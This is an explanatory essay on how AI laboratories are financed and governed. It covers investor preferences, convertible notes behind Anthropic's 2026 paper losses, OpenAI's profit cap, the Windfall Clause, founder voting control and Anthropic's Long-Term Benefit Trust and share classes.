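Preferences also add up across funding rounds. A laboratory that has raised $6 billion, all with one-times preferences, can be sold for $6 billion and leave its ordinary shareholders with nothing. Listing on a stock exchange normally removes the problem, because preferred shares usually convert to ordinary ones then.

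Terms like these affect how Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI, one of the largest in the industry. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, but it calculates its share of OpenAI's results from what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, rather than taking 27% of them. It uses this method because its "liquidation rights and priorities" differ from its ownership share, according to a Microsoft filing quoted by the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

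### Investors against employees in a modest sale

At the $4 billion sale, the founders and employees own 80% of the laboratory but receive half of the money. If they hold 80 million shares, they get $25 a share, compared with the $40 they would have received if everyone held ordinary stock. The investor bought in at a headline price of $100 a share.

The two groups can also disagree about whether to sell the company. Suppose a buyer offers $2.5 billion for a company that, if it isn't sold, is equally likely to end up worth $5 billion or nothing. Both choices have an expected value of $2.5 billion. The investor would get $2 billion from the sale and an average of $1 billion from carrying on, so the investor wants to sell. The employees would get $0.5 billion from the sale and an average of $1.5 billion from carrying on, so they want to carry on. The employees are in the same position as Jensen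 and Meckling's indebted owner, and the investor is in the same position as the lender.

At a higher price the positions reverse. Suppose the buyer offers $10 billion, and carrying on gives the company even odds of being worth $16 billion or $2 billion. Carrying on is worth $9 billion on average, $1 billion less than the offer. The investor still prefers it, because the investor would get $2 billion from either the sale or the bad outcome, and $3.2 billion from the good one. The employees would give up a certain $8 billion for an average of $6.4 billion.

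The investor receives $2 billion at any sale price between $2 billion and $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to hold out for a better offer within that range. If a hasty sale lowers the price, employees bear the whole loss.

When the translation software company Trados was sold for $60 million in 2005, preferred shareholders received about $52 million, managers received about $8 million under a bonus plan, and ordinary shareholders received nothing. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in 2013 that the directors had not followed a fair process, but the ordinary shareholders still lost because the court found that their shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

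Staff at an AI laboratory have more bargaining power than those shareholders did. A buyer often pays mainly for the staff, who can refuse to join it, so the buyer or the investors may set aside part of the price for those who stay. Former employees who kept their shares lack this bargaining power because they have no work to withhold.

### Protection against cheaper rounds

Investors also worry that the company will later sell shares for less than they paid. Anti-dilution terms compensate them by letting each preferred share convert into more than one ordinary share. Suppose the investor in the example bought 20 million of the laboratory's 100 million shares at $100. The laboratory then runs into trouble and sells 20 million new shares at $50, raising $1 billion.

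Under a *full ratchet*, the investor's conversion price drops to the new price. The original $2 billion now converts at $50 a share, into 40 million shares. A *weighted average* clause takes account of how small the cheap round was:

new conversion price = old price × (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*),

where *A* is the number of shares before the round, *B* is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and *C* is the number the company actually issued. Here that gives $100 × (100 + 10) / (100 + 20), or $91.67, and the investor's $2 billion converts into 21.8 million shares.

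| Protection | First investor | Founders and employees | New investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Weighted average | 17.9% | 65.7% | 16.4% |
| Full ratchet | 28.6% | 57.1% | 14.3% |

The ratchet raises the first investor's stake from 20% to 28.6% after a round in which that investor put in nothing. Most of the increase comes out of the founders' and employees' stakes. The rest comes out of the new investor's stake, so a new investor who has read the contract will offer less than $50 a share. A lower price triggers a further adjustment, so a ratchet can make a struggling laboratory harder to rescue. A weighted-average adjustment is more common and gives the first investor fewer extra shares.

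### Convertible notes and Anthropic's $104 billion loss

A convertible note starts as a loan, so the parties can agree on the amount invested now and postpone valuing the company. According to GeekWire, the note usually converts to equity when the company reaches a funding threshold or valuation target, or when the note matures.

The number of shares an investor receives from a convertible note can depend on a later share price or be fixed in advance. A typical start-up note converts at a discount to the share price in the next funding round. With a 20% discount, a $100 million note becomes $125 million of stock, whatever the new price. If the number of shares is fixed, the note's value follows the share price. For example, if a $100 million note converts into 10 million shares and the share price rises from $10 to $50, the holder's claim is worth $500 million.

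Accounting rules can make that gain look like a large loss for the company. The note is still legally a debt, so the company lists it as a liability. If the company carries the liability at fair value, an estimate of what the claim is worth today, it must raise the figure from $100 million to $500 million and record the $400 million difference as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. If it had sold 10 million ordinary shares for the same money, it would have recorded no such loss, because a company does not revalue its own shares in this way.

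Anthropic reported such charges in 2026. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, and EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that to convertible notes. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic lost about $104 billion on paper over the nine months, while its cash and short-term investments rose from $20.28 billion to $131.85 billion, according to SmartAsset, mainly because it was selling stock.

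Amazon bought $8 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has since converted some of them into preferred stock. The remaining notes had a principal of $6.2 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026, and they convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated from the prospectus, in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, that these notes were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83. Because the number of shares is fixed, every extra dollar on the share price added $1.84 billion to the amount Anthropic had to report as owed.

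Before the listing, Amazon and Anthropic each estimated that share price, and their estimates differed. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared their filings and found that Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion gap is more than twelve times Anthropic's operating loss for the nine months.

The loss is a poor guide to Anthropic's business, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) on the grounds that the notes are "already de facto converted". But the other shareholders bear a cost, because Amazon will receive stock worth $152.8 billion in exchange for $6.2 billion of debt. They took on that cost when Anthropic fixed the number of shares, and the accounts recorded it only as the price rose. An investor who had bought ordinary shares at $3.37 would have made the same gain without any loss appearing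 in Anthropic's results.

The charges may well continue. A contractual limit of 12% on Amazon's ownership allowed only about 16% of the notes' shares to convert at the offering. The remainder converts at the end of each quarter as room opens under the limit, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever is left at maturity. Until then, if Anthropic's share price rises by $10, it will report a loss of about $15 billion on the 1.55 billion shares still to come, and if the price falls by $10, it will report a gain of the same size. (The remaining notes also have a protection against cheaper prices. They convert at the lowest of $3.37, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price, so Amazon would receive more shares if the stock collapsed.)

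Investors record the other side of these entries as gains. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Amazon's first-quarter earnings included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, more than half of its pre-tax income. OpenAI's accounts show the same gap between operating and overall losses as Anthropic's. On revenue of $13.07 billion, OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from operations and $60.4 billion overall. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* attributes the difference to revaluing convertible and preferred securities. Unlike Anthropic's operating loss, which is small relative to its revenue, OpenAI's is a serious cost in itself.

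Not every note is a disguised share purchase. Anthropic also covers chip rent with notes that accumulate interest at 9%, under a $42 billion arrangement with Broadcom (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### OpenAI's profit cap

All the terms described so far protect investors if the company does badly, without limiting their gains. OpenAI did limit gains when it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI announced a multiple of 100 for the first round of investors and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell.

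An early OpenAI investor who put in $10 million has a cap of $1 billion. If the stake would be worth $5 billion without the cap, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $4 billion. If the stake would be worth $900 million, the cap has no effect.

The operating agreement, the contract among the owners of the for-profit arm, carried a prominent warning that investors could lose everything, that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that its duty to its mission came first. It advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody could know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning may have protected OpenAI better than the cap did, because an investor who had signed the agreement would struggle to complain in court that the company had put safety ahead of returns.

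The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI planned to raise its caps on investor returns by 20% a year from 2025. Nine such increases would raise the $1 billion limit in the example to $5.2 billion, and the nonprofit would no longer receive its $4 billion unless the stake had grown too. After twenty years, the cap would be over 3,800 times the original investment. A cap that rises by 20% a year limits only investors whose holdings grow faster than that for a long time.

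The effect of a hundredfold cap on an investor's choices depends on how close the company is to reaching it. Suppose the early investor, whose returns are capped at $1 billion, can influence the choice between a safe project, which makes the stake worth $50 million for certain, and an ambitious one with a 10% chance of making it worth $1 billion. The ambitious project is worth $100 million on average with or without the cap, so the investor prefers it either way. Some years later, the choice is between a certain $900 million and a 25% chance of $5 billion. The risky option is worth $1.25 billion on average without the cap but only $250 million with it, so the cap leads the investor to choose the safe one. The cap therefore removes the temptation described earlier, to risk enormous harm to outsiders for an enormous payoff, but only once the company is already very valuable.

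It also passes that temptation to the nonprofit. In the second choice, the nonprofit collects nothing from this stake under the safe project and $1 billion on average under the gamble. Because the nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the arrangement made the company more careful only if the nonprofit's directors cared more about preventing public harm than about having money to spend on the public good.

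In 2019, OpenAI's hundredfold cap on investors' returns seemed unlikely to matter, but that soon changed. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collect a little over $10 billion. That is about 1.2% of the $852 billion at which OpenAI valued itself in March 2026. The original cap would have cost those investors money if they still held more than that share of the company. Microsoft invested $13 billion later, and its stake had grown to $135 billion by OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is a little over ten times its investment, which would exceed a tenfold cap but not a hundredfold one.

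Later investors had stronger reasons to object. If returns are capped at *m* times the investment, the chance of success must be at least 1/*m* for the investor to break even on average, however large the success. That minimum is 1% with a cap of 100 times, which a venture fund can accept, but 10% with a cap of ten times. An investor who thinks OpenAI might become the most valuable company in history would also earn nothing beyond the cap if that happened. The same investor could buy shares in Anthropic or xAI with no cap. Sam Altman told employees in May 2025 that the structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

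SoftBank's contract made half of its planned $40 billion investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring and lifting its caps on investor returns, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when the nonprofit received shares and a warrant in place of its claim on returns above them.

### The Windfall Clause

A company can promise to share extreme profits without limiting any investor's return. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019) and a longer report in 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. *Democratising AI* (2023), which surveys ways to spread the gains from AI, calls the clause a middle-ground approach and notes a concern that taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories earned monopoly profits.

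The 2020 report measures profits as a share of world economic output. Under its sample schedule, a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits pays nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about 10% of its profits.

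For investors this is much milder than OpenAI's cap. Losing a tenth of the payoff raises a break-even chance of success from 2.5% to about 2.8%, whereas the cap in the $10 million example raised it from 0.2% to 1%. A laboratory that signed would be at only a small disadvantage against rivals that did not. O'Keefe and colleagues also use the low expected cost to argue that directors may legally make such a promise. Directors have wide freedom to make corporate gifts, and a promise made while a windfall is unlikely costs shareholders little and may earn the company goodwill at once. PBC directors should have even more freedom, since the law requires them to consider more than shareholders' returns.

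Enforcement is the harder problem, and the first difficulty is defining "profit". Alphabet earned a record $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would exceed the sample schedule's lowest threshold without the kind of breakthrough the clause is meant to cover. Nearly half of that profit, $28.7 billion, came from marking up Alphabet's stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, as Fortune reported. Anthropic reported a $104 billion loss largely because it had become more valuable. A clause tied to net income could therefore require donations from an investor's paper gains and nothing from the laboratory whose success produced them. Drafters could avoid this by using operating profit or cash flow, but a company could still move income into affiliates or spend it before year-end. Tax authorities face the same tricks, and a contract can copy the usual remedies, which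 are to count the whole corporate group, require audited accounts and bind any successor company.

Someone must also be able to sue if the company does not pay, and "humanity" cannot. The contract could name an independent foundation as the recipient, with the right to demand payment. That works as long as the foundation stays independent, because the parties to a contract can agree to change it, and a company about to owe $209 billion would have a strong incentive to ask for a change.

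The most serious doubt is whether the clause could be enforced against a company that actually earns a tenth of the world's output. Such a company might have lawyers no court could match, or enough political power to ignore a judgment. Defenders can reply that it could ignore tax law just as easily, and that a public promise gives employees, customers and governments a clear standard to hold it to. This reply is convincing if the company is very rich but courts still work. In the most extreme case, defenders can only hope that the company's leaders want to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that they do not offer the clause as a "bullet-proof solution".

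Transferring shares in advance avoids some of these difficulties. A foundation that already owns 10% of a laboratory does not have to define a windfall or wait for a donation, because its wealth rises with that of the other shareholders. It has to rely on an outside shareholder's ordinary protections against a company that withholds dividends or dilutes its stake. Who holds the shares also matters. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into what it calls a Public Benefit Fund, but Cape Fear Advisors found that the holder is a wholly owned subsidiary, so the company still controls the shares.

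## Dividing votes among founders, investors and employees

Two founders with the same number of shares can have very different power, depending on the votes attached to the shares and a few contracts that shareholders sign when they invest. One founder may be able to block any sale of the company, while the other's investors can sell it without asking.

### What each tool can stop

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Anthropic describes the default arrangement as one in which shareholders elect and can remove the directors. A group with 51% of the votes can normally fill every seat. Shareholders often prevent this by signing a voting agreement that divides the seats among them. For example, the founders might name two directors, the investors might name two, and both sides might agree on a fifth. The American venture capital association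 NVCA (2024) publishes a model voting agreement and notes that such agreements can cover more than board seats.

| Tool | What its holder can stop | What its holder cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Any proposal, if enough other directors agree | A decision that most of the other directors support |
| Veto for preferred shareholders | Actions listed in the contract, usually a sale of the company or new shares that rank ahead of theirs | Anything off the list, such as the release of a model |
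| Information rights | Nothing directly, though regular accounts give early warning | Any decision |
| Right to buy into later rounds | Dilution of its own stake, if it can pay | The round itself |
| Forced-sale clause ("drag-along") | A minority's refusal to join a sale | A sale it dislikes, if others can trigger the clause |
| Proxy (a right to vote someone else's shares) | Whatever those votes can block | Decisions that need no shareholder vote |
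| Non-voting shares | Only the few changes on which the law gives every share a vote | Everything else |

The holder of a veto cannot force a company to act, but can demand concessions in exchange for consent. A laboratory with two months of cash left may have to offer a great deal to an investor who can block its next funding round.

The stated purposes of another model contract from NVCA (2024), the investors' rights agreement, include giving investors the right to buy into later rounds and the right to receive company information. Buying into later rounds can be expensive. In the earlier example of a second round at $300 a share, the first investor would have had to pay another $1 billion to stay at 10%.

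The important term in a forced-sale clause is who can trigger it. In the earlier example of a $2.5 billion offer, the investor wanted to sell and the employees wanted to carry on. If preferred shareholders alone can trigger the clause, the investor can force that sale on the employees. Also requiring approval from a majority of the ordinary shares protects the employees, but it gives founders who hold most of those shares a veto over every offer.

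A proxy lets a founder transfer shares but keep the votes. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the papers for Anthropic's listing that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities. Non-voting shares let a company raise money from an investor without giving the investor a vote. Amazon and Google hold such shares in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The shares gain votes if their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

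### Why control might move with performance

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies a bargain between an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also values things that bring in no money, such as pursuing a favorite line of research. Their contract cannot specify the right decision for every future situation, so it has to settle who will decide.

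Suppose a laboratory needs $2 billion and, for simplicity, the investor will receive all the money the laboratory ever makes. After a year the results are equally likely to be good or bad, and someone must decide whether to continue or sell the laboratory to a larger company.

| Results | Money from carrying on | Value to the founder of carrying on | Money from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
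| Bad | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

Counting both people's interests, carrying on is better after good results ($4.0 billion, against $3.2 billion from selling), and selling is better after bad results ($1.0 billion, against $0.7 billion from carrying on).

If the investor always has the right to decide, it will always sell. Selling returns $2.1 billion on average, enough to cover the $2 billion, but it wastes $0.8 billion of joint value whenever the results are good. The founder has no money to pay the investor to agree to continue.

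A founder who always decides whether to continue will carry on even after bad results, unless the investor pays them to stop. A founder who bargains hard would demand nearly all of the $0.8 billion that the investor gains from stopping. The investor would then receive about $1.6 billion on average, and so would refuse to fund the laboratory in the first place.

If the founder decides after good results and the investor after bad ones, the investor averages exactly $2 billion and the right decision is made in both cases. One of Aghion and Bolton's main results identifies when this kind of contingent control is the best arrangement. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the result needs an additional condition. In the example, a contract that varied the split of the money with the results could achieve some of the same benefits. In a later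 model, Yerramilli (2011) found that only two arrangements could be best, one where the investor always has control and one where managers keep it only after good interim performance.

These models include only the interests of the founder and the investor who sign the contract. If the founder's non-financial aim is to hold back a dangerous system, giving the investor control after bad results removes that restraint when the company most needs money.

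### What venture contracts contain

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) compared such theories with real contracts. Fourteen venture capital firms gave them the financing documents for 213 investments made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. For each investment, they recorded who held the financial claims, board seats and votes, and which of these would change if the company did well or badly.

Venture investors held about half of the financial claims, founders about 30%, and employees and other investors the rest. Control was more mixed.

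| Who had control | All rounds | First venture rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Investors had a board majority | 25% | 12% |
| Founders had a board majority | 14% | 20% |
| Neither had a board majority | 61% | 68% |
| Investors had most votes if management met all its milestones | 53% | 41% |
| Investors had most votes if management missed them | 69% | 61% |
| Voting control could switch with later events | 18% | 25% |

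In one contract, the investors gained voting control if operating earnings fell below an agreed amount. In 79% of rounds, the investors could demand their money back after a period, typically five years. If the company could not pay, some contracts gave them control of the board or the right to sell the company.

By contrast, investors gave up control if the company did well. In 95% of rounds, their preferred stock would convert to ordinary stock, losing its special rights, if the company listed on a stock exchange on good enough terms. The median contract required a listing price of three times what the investors had paid, which over four years is a return of about 31% a year.

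Kaplan and Stromberg also found that investors with voting and board majorities were more likely to pay in installments tied to milestones, so investors did not treat control and staged payment as substitutes. Employees and smaller investors had the least control relative to their stake, with about 22% of the financial claims but only 13% of the votes. One reason is that employees' stock options carry no votes until employees earn them and turn them into shares.

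The pattern fits the idea of contingent control quite well, though in most contracts voting control could not switch. The contracts came from firms the researchers already knew and covered 59% of the companies' financing rounds. That may tilt the sample toward skillful investors, but this matters less for a study of contract terms than for a study of returns.

### When investors compete

These findings may not apply well to an AI laboratory that many investors want to fund. The median round in the sample was $4.5 million, and only 17% of the rounds involved founders who had already taken a company public or sold one. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised more than 400 times that median in its first large round.

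The theory predicts that such founders will give up less control. In the numerical example, an investor who accepted permanent founder control got back $1.6 billion on average, less than the $2 billion the laboratory needed. If the laboratory needed only $1.5 billion, an investor could accept founder control and still expect a profit. Competition among investors also helps founders keep control, because an investor who insists on a trigger may lose the deal to one who doesn't.

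Even without a trigger in the contract, control can depend on performance, because a laboratory that has to raise money every year or two also has to renegotiate its terms that often. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, notes that founders have to earn unusual control again in each round, and that new investors will ask for ordinary terms if performance has been mediocre. Kaplan and Stromberg's data are consistent with this: investors hold a board majority about twice as often across all rounds as in first rounds. A founder with plenty of cash can put off renegotiating for years.

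### Anthropic's board before its listing

Anthropic's investors had supplied tens of billions of dollars by October 2026 and could elect one of its seven directors. Four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described this arrangement on October 7, based on the company's certificate of incorporation, while the company was preparing to list its shares.

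| Who elected them | Seats | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

Razavi is from the venture firm Spark Capital (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*), so investors had 14% of the board seats, compared with an average of 41% in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample.

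The investor-elected director could vote on everything that came before the board but could not block a decision alone. Her only special power under the certificate was to approve certain kinds of new stock, such as stock for a new employee option plan. The board could still issue that stock without her approval, but doing so would trigger protections against dilution, and shareholders without those protections would be diluted further.

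Earlier versions of the certificate had given the investor-elected director more power. Certain decisions, listed in a private agreement with investors, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the directors, which meant five on a full board of seven. The trust's four appointees therefore needed the support of the investors' director or one of the Amodeis. By October, the certificate no longer contained that rule. loops thought the investors' rights agreement, then still private, probably gave the director some other powers. Anthropic published that agreement with its listing papers on October 26.

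The vacancy on Anthropic's board gave Razavi more influence than the certificate suggests. Anthropic had announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving them with three of the six remaining directors. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Razavi could therefore decide a dispute between the Amodeis and the trust's appointees, because her vote would either give the appointees a four-to-two majority or create a tie for Dario Amodei to break.

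The founders had no extra votes at this stage. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they would first get extra votes through the listing. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders hold about 240 million shares each. Together, that is roughly a tenth of the company.

### Founder control at Thinking Machines Lab

Murati reportedly obtained much stronger terms. In spring 2025, The Information described documents for potential investors in which her vote on the board weighed as much as all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the other directors' combined four, so she would win every vote she cast. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, lists accepting an acquisition offer and firing executives among the decisions Murati could veto. The reports came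 before the round closed, and the company declined to comment on them.

The founding team was also to receive shares with 100 votes each. If founders' shares have *k* votes and all others have one, the founders have a majority as soon as they own more than

1 / (*k* + 1)

of the company. With ten votes a share, that is 9.1%. With 100 votes it is just under 1%, so the founders could sell nearly everything and still choose the directors.

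The weighted vote protects Murati from being outvoted on the board, while the high-vote shares help the founding team stop other shareholders from replacing the board. Unless a contract guaranteed Murati's seat, her co-founders may have been the only people with enough votes to remove her.

In January 2026, two Thinking Machines co-founders, chief technology officer Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI* (2026). Kahn and Goldman (2026) count three departures from the founding team that week, when the company was valued at $12 billion. Murati's votes let her choose Soumith Chintala as the new technology chief, but voting rights could not make researchers stay.

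Investors have other ways to discourage founders from leaving. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, 41% of financing rounds required founders to forfeit some shares if they left early, and about 70% barred them from working for a competitor. California, where most American AI laboratories are based, does not enforce such bans. Anthropic has a narrower rule for its new class of employee voting stock. Rijo reports that holders lose the stock if they join a rival, though it has no financial value.

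The departures also weaken one reason for accepting Murati's terms, since that reason depends on her team staying. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle that, in the worst case, an investor could expect a company like Microsoft to pay a billion or two for Murati and her team. The liquidation preference would then return the investor's money.

### Protection or lack of accountability

Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures argues in Garfinkle's article that the weighted vote solves the problem of investors gaining board seats with each round until they outnumber the founders and independent directors. A founder with secure votes can turn down a quick sale, spend three years on research that produces nothing to show at the next funding round, or delay a product that seems unsafe while competitors release theirs. This protection ends when the company runs out of money, because a founder can't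 use votes to make anyone invest.

The founder can also use the same votes to release an unsafe product over every other director's objection. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that a vote like Murati's "invalidates the core function of the board", since the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell. The financial penalty for a bad decision may also be small. A founder who controls a company but owns only 2% of it loses $20 million for every $1 billion of value the decision destroys, and may accept that loss to keep the job.

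I find the accountability argument stronger for a frontier laboratory, because the people who might be harmed have no votes under either arrangement. Other directors can at least demand reasons from the founder and refuse consent. But investors may prefer a faster release, so replacing the founder with them would help protect the public only if some directors had a duty or a reason to care about harm to outsiders.

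Most evidence on which arrangement is better for shareholders comes from listed companies with dual-class shares, where some shares have more votes than others. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, consider the research on these companies' value inconclusive. They found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies, which counts against the fear that unequal votes make a leader impossible to remove. This is weak evidence about founders, because the comparison also includes chief executives who are not founders.

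The finance professor Jay Ritter, who keeps the standard count of American listings, found dual-class shares at 37 of the 90 companies that listed in 2025 (41%), compared with 10% over the whole period since 1980 (*Initial Public Offerings*, 2026). Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had dual-class shares. Ritter also compared average three-year returns for companies that listed from 1980 to 2024.

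| Type of company | Number | Three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

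"Similar" companies here are older listed companies matched by size and by the ratio of accounting value to market value. When each company is measured against its matches, dual-class technology companies did 21 points better than single-class ones. Outside technology, the gap was under 2 points.

The 21 points do not measure the effect of founder control. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors badly want their shares, so the dual-class group probably contains more of the strongest companies. The dot-com crash also hurt the single-class group more, because about 20% of its technology companies had gone public in 1999 and 2000, compared with 13% of the dual-class ones. The 2022 slump in technology shares had the opposite effect, since 18% of the dual-class group had listed in 2021 and only 2% of the single-class group. A few very large gains can also raise an average across 309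 companies, and Ritter gives no medians.

The returns start from the closing price on the first day of trading, so they leave out the first-day jump, which averaged 33% for dual-class technology companies. For companies that listed in 2023 and 2024, Ritter could measure returns only to the end of 2025, which is less than three years. Even three years is a short time to judge a founder who may keep control for decades. The data also leave out private companies that failed under a founder nobody could overrule, because they never reached the stock exchange.

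## Giving a mission body power over the board

Founders and investors can divide all of a company's votes between themselves, leaving none for the people whom a dangerous AI system might harm. A mission body is meant to represent those people. It is a trust, foundation or similar body with a duty to protect the company's stated purpose and some legal power to do so, usually the power to choose directors. Investors still supply the money. In the purest version, the people who run the mission body own no part of the company and gain nothing when its value rises.

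Anthropic made an economic argument for such a body in 2023, when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It argued that some of AI's harms fall on the public, which has no contract through which to seek compensation. Anthropic's PBC form let directors weigh the public's interests, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue those directors. Anthropic meant the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", with power over the board but no claim on the profits.

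A mission body must be hard to remove but possible to correct. If investors can easily dissolve it, they will be tempted to do so the first time it costs them a lot of money. But if nobody can correct or dissolve it, a few people could ruin the company despite having no stake in it, and investors who foresee that will pay less for the shares.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic had five classes of common stock after its listing in November 2026. The table draws on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus and the accounts by Lichtenberg and Rijo. "General votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

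| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total while Class F exists | Full | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | No ending condition |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
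| T (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No expiry date |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None | A company owned by seven founders (the "Founder LLC") | When fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
| E | Certain limited matters only | None | Employees other than the founders | The holder loses it on joining a rival |

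The Class F share keeps Anthropic's seven founders at 50.1% of the votes however many shares they give away or the company issues, as long as enough of them stay in the LLC. Ordinary high-vote shares would not do this. The founders own about a tenth of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with 2%. With ten votes on each of their remaining shares and one vote on everyone else's, they would have about 17% of the votes.

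### Electing the seven directors

The trust fills four of the seven board seats by itself. Classes A and F vote together on the other three. If every Class A share opposed the founders' candidate, the candidate would still win 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

An early copy of the filing named Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of those three seats and left the third open, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. None of the five classes reserves a seat for outside investors, although those investors supplied most of the money and had elected one director before the listing.

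*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cautions against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1%, because the founders have a majority among shareholders and the trust's appointees have a majority on the board. If the board splits over whether to dismiss the chief executive, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if they all agree, and the founders' side wins if one of the four votes with it.

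### Approving a merger

Under Delaware's default rule, a merger needs approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of all the votes. Suppose a larger company offers to buy Anthropic for a third more than its market price.

The founders and the trust's four directors can each block a sale, but public investors can neither block nor force one. If the trust's directors reject the offer, shareholders never vote on it. If the board accepts but the founders vote no, the merger fails even if every Class A holder votes for it, because Class A holders have only 49.9% of the votes. If the board and the founders both accept, the merger passes even if every Class A holder votes against it.

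A company's charter can require a larger vote than the default. If it requires two-thirds, for example, the founders would also need about a third of the Class A votes. A prospective buyer should therefore read the charter first.

The trust has no vote on a merger and acts only through the directors it elects. If the MPower ruling stands, the *Revlon* duty to seek the highest price does not bind the directors of a PBC, so they could reject the highest bid because they distrusted the bidder's safety practices.

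### Removing or altering the trust

In 2023, Anthropic expected that most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. Because the trust was an experiment, the company also added "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would grow as the trust gained power over the board.

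Anthropic did not give the percentages at the time. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an older version of the charter, quotes a clause that may have been the failsafe. It allowed a change by either of two routes. The first required approval from founders, half the earliest preferred stock, and 75% of the votes of the later preferred stock. The second required 85% of all votes, excluding non-voting shares and the trust's own. Any group with more than 15% of those votes could have blocked a change by the second route.

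By September 2026 the charter contained no such override. loops found that converting the trust's shares into ordinary ones required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

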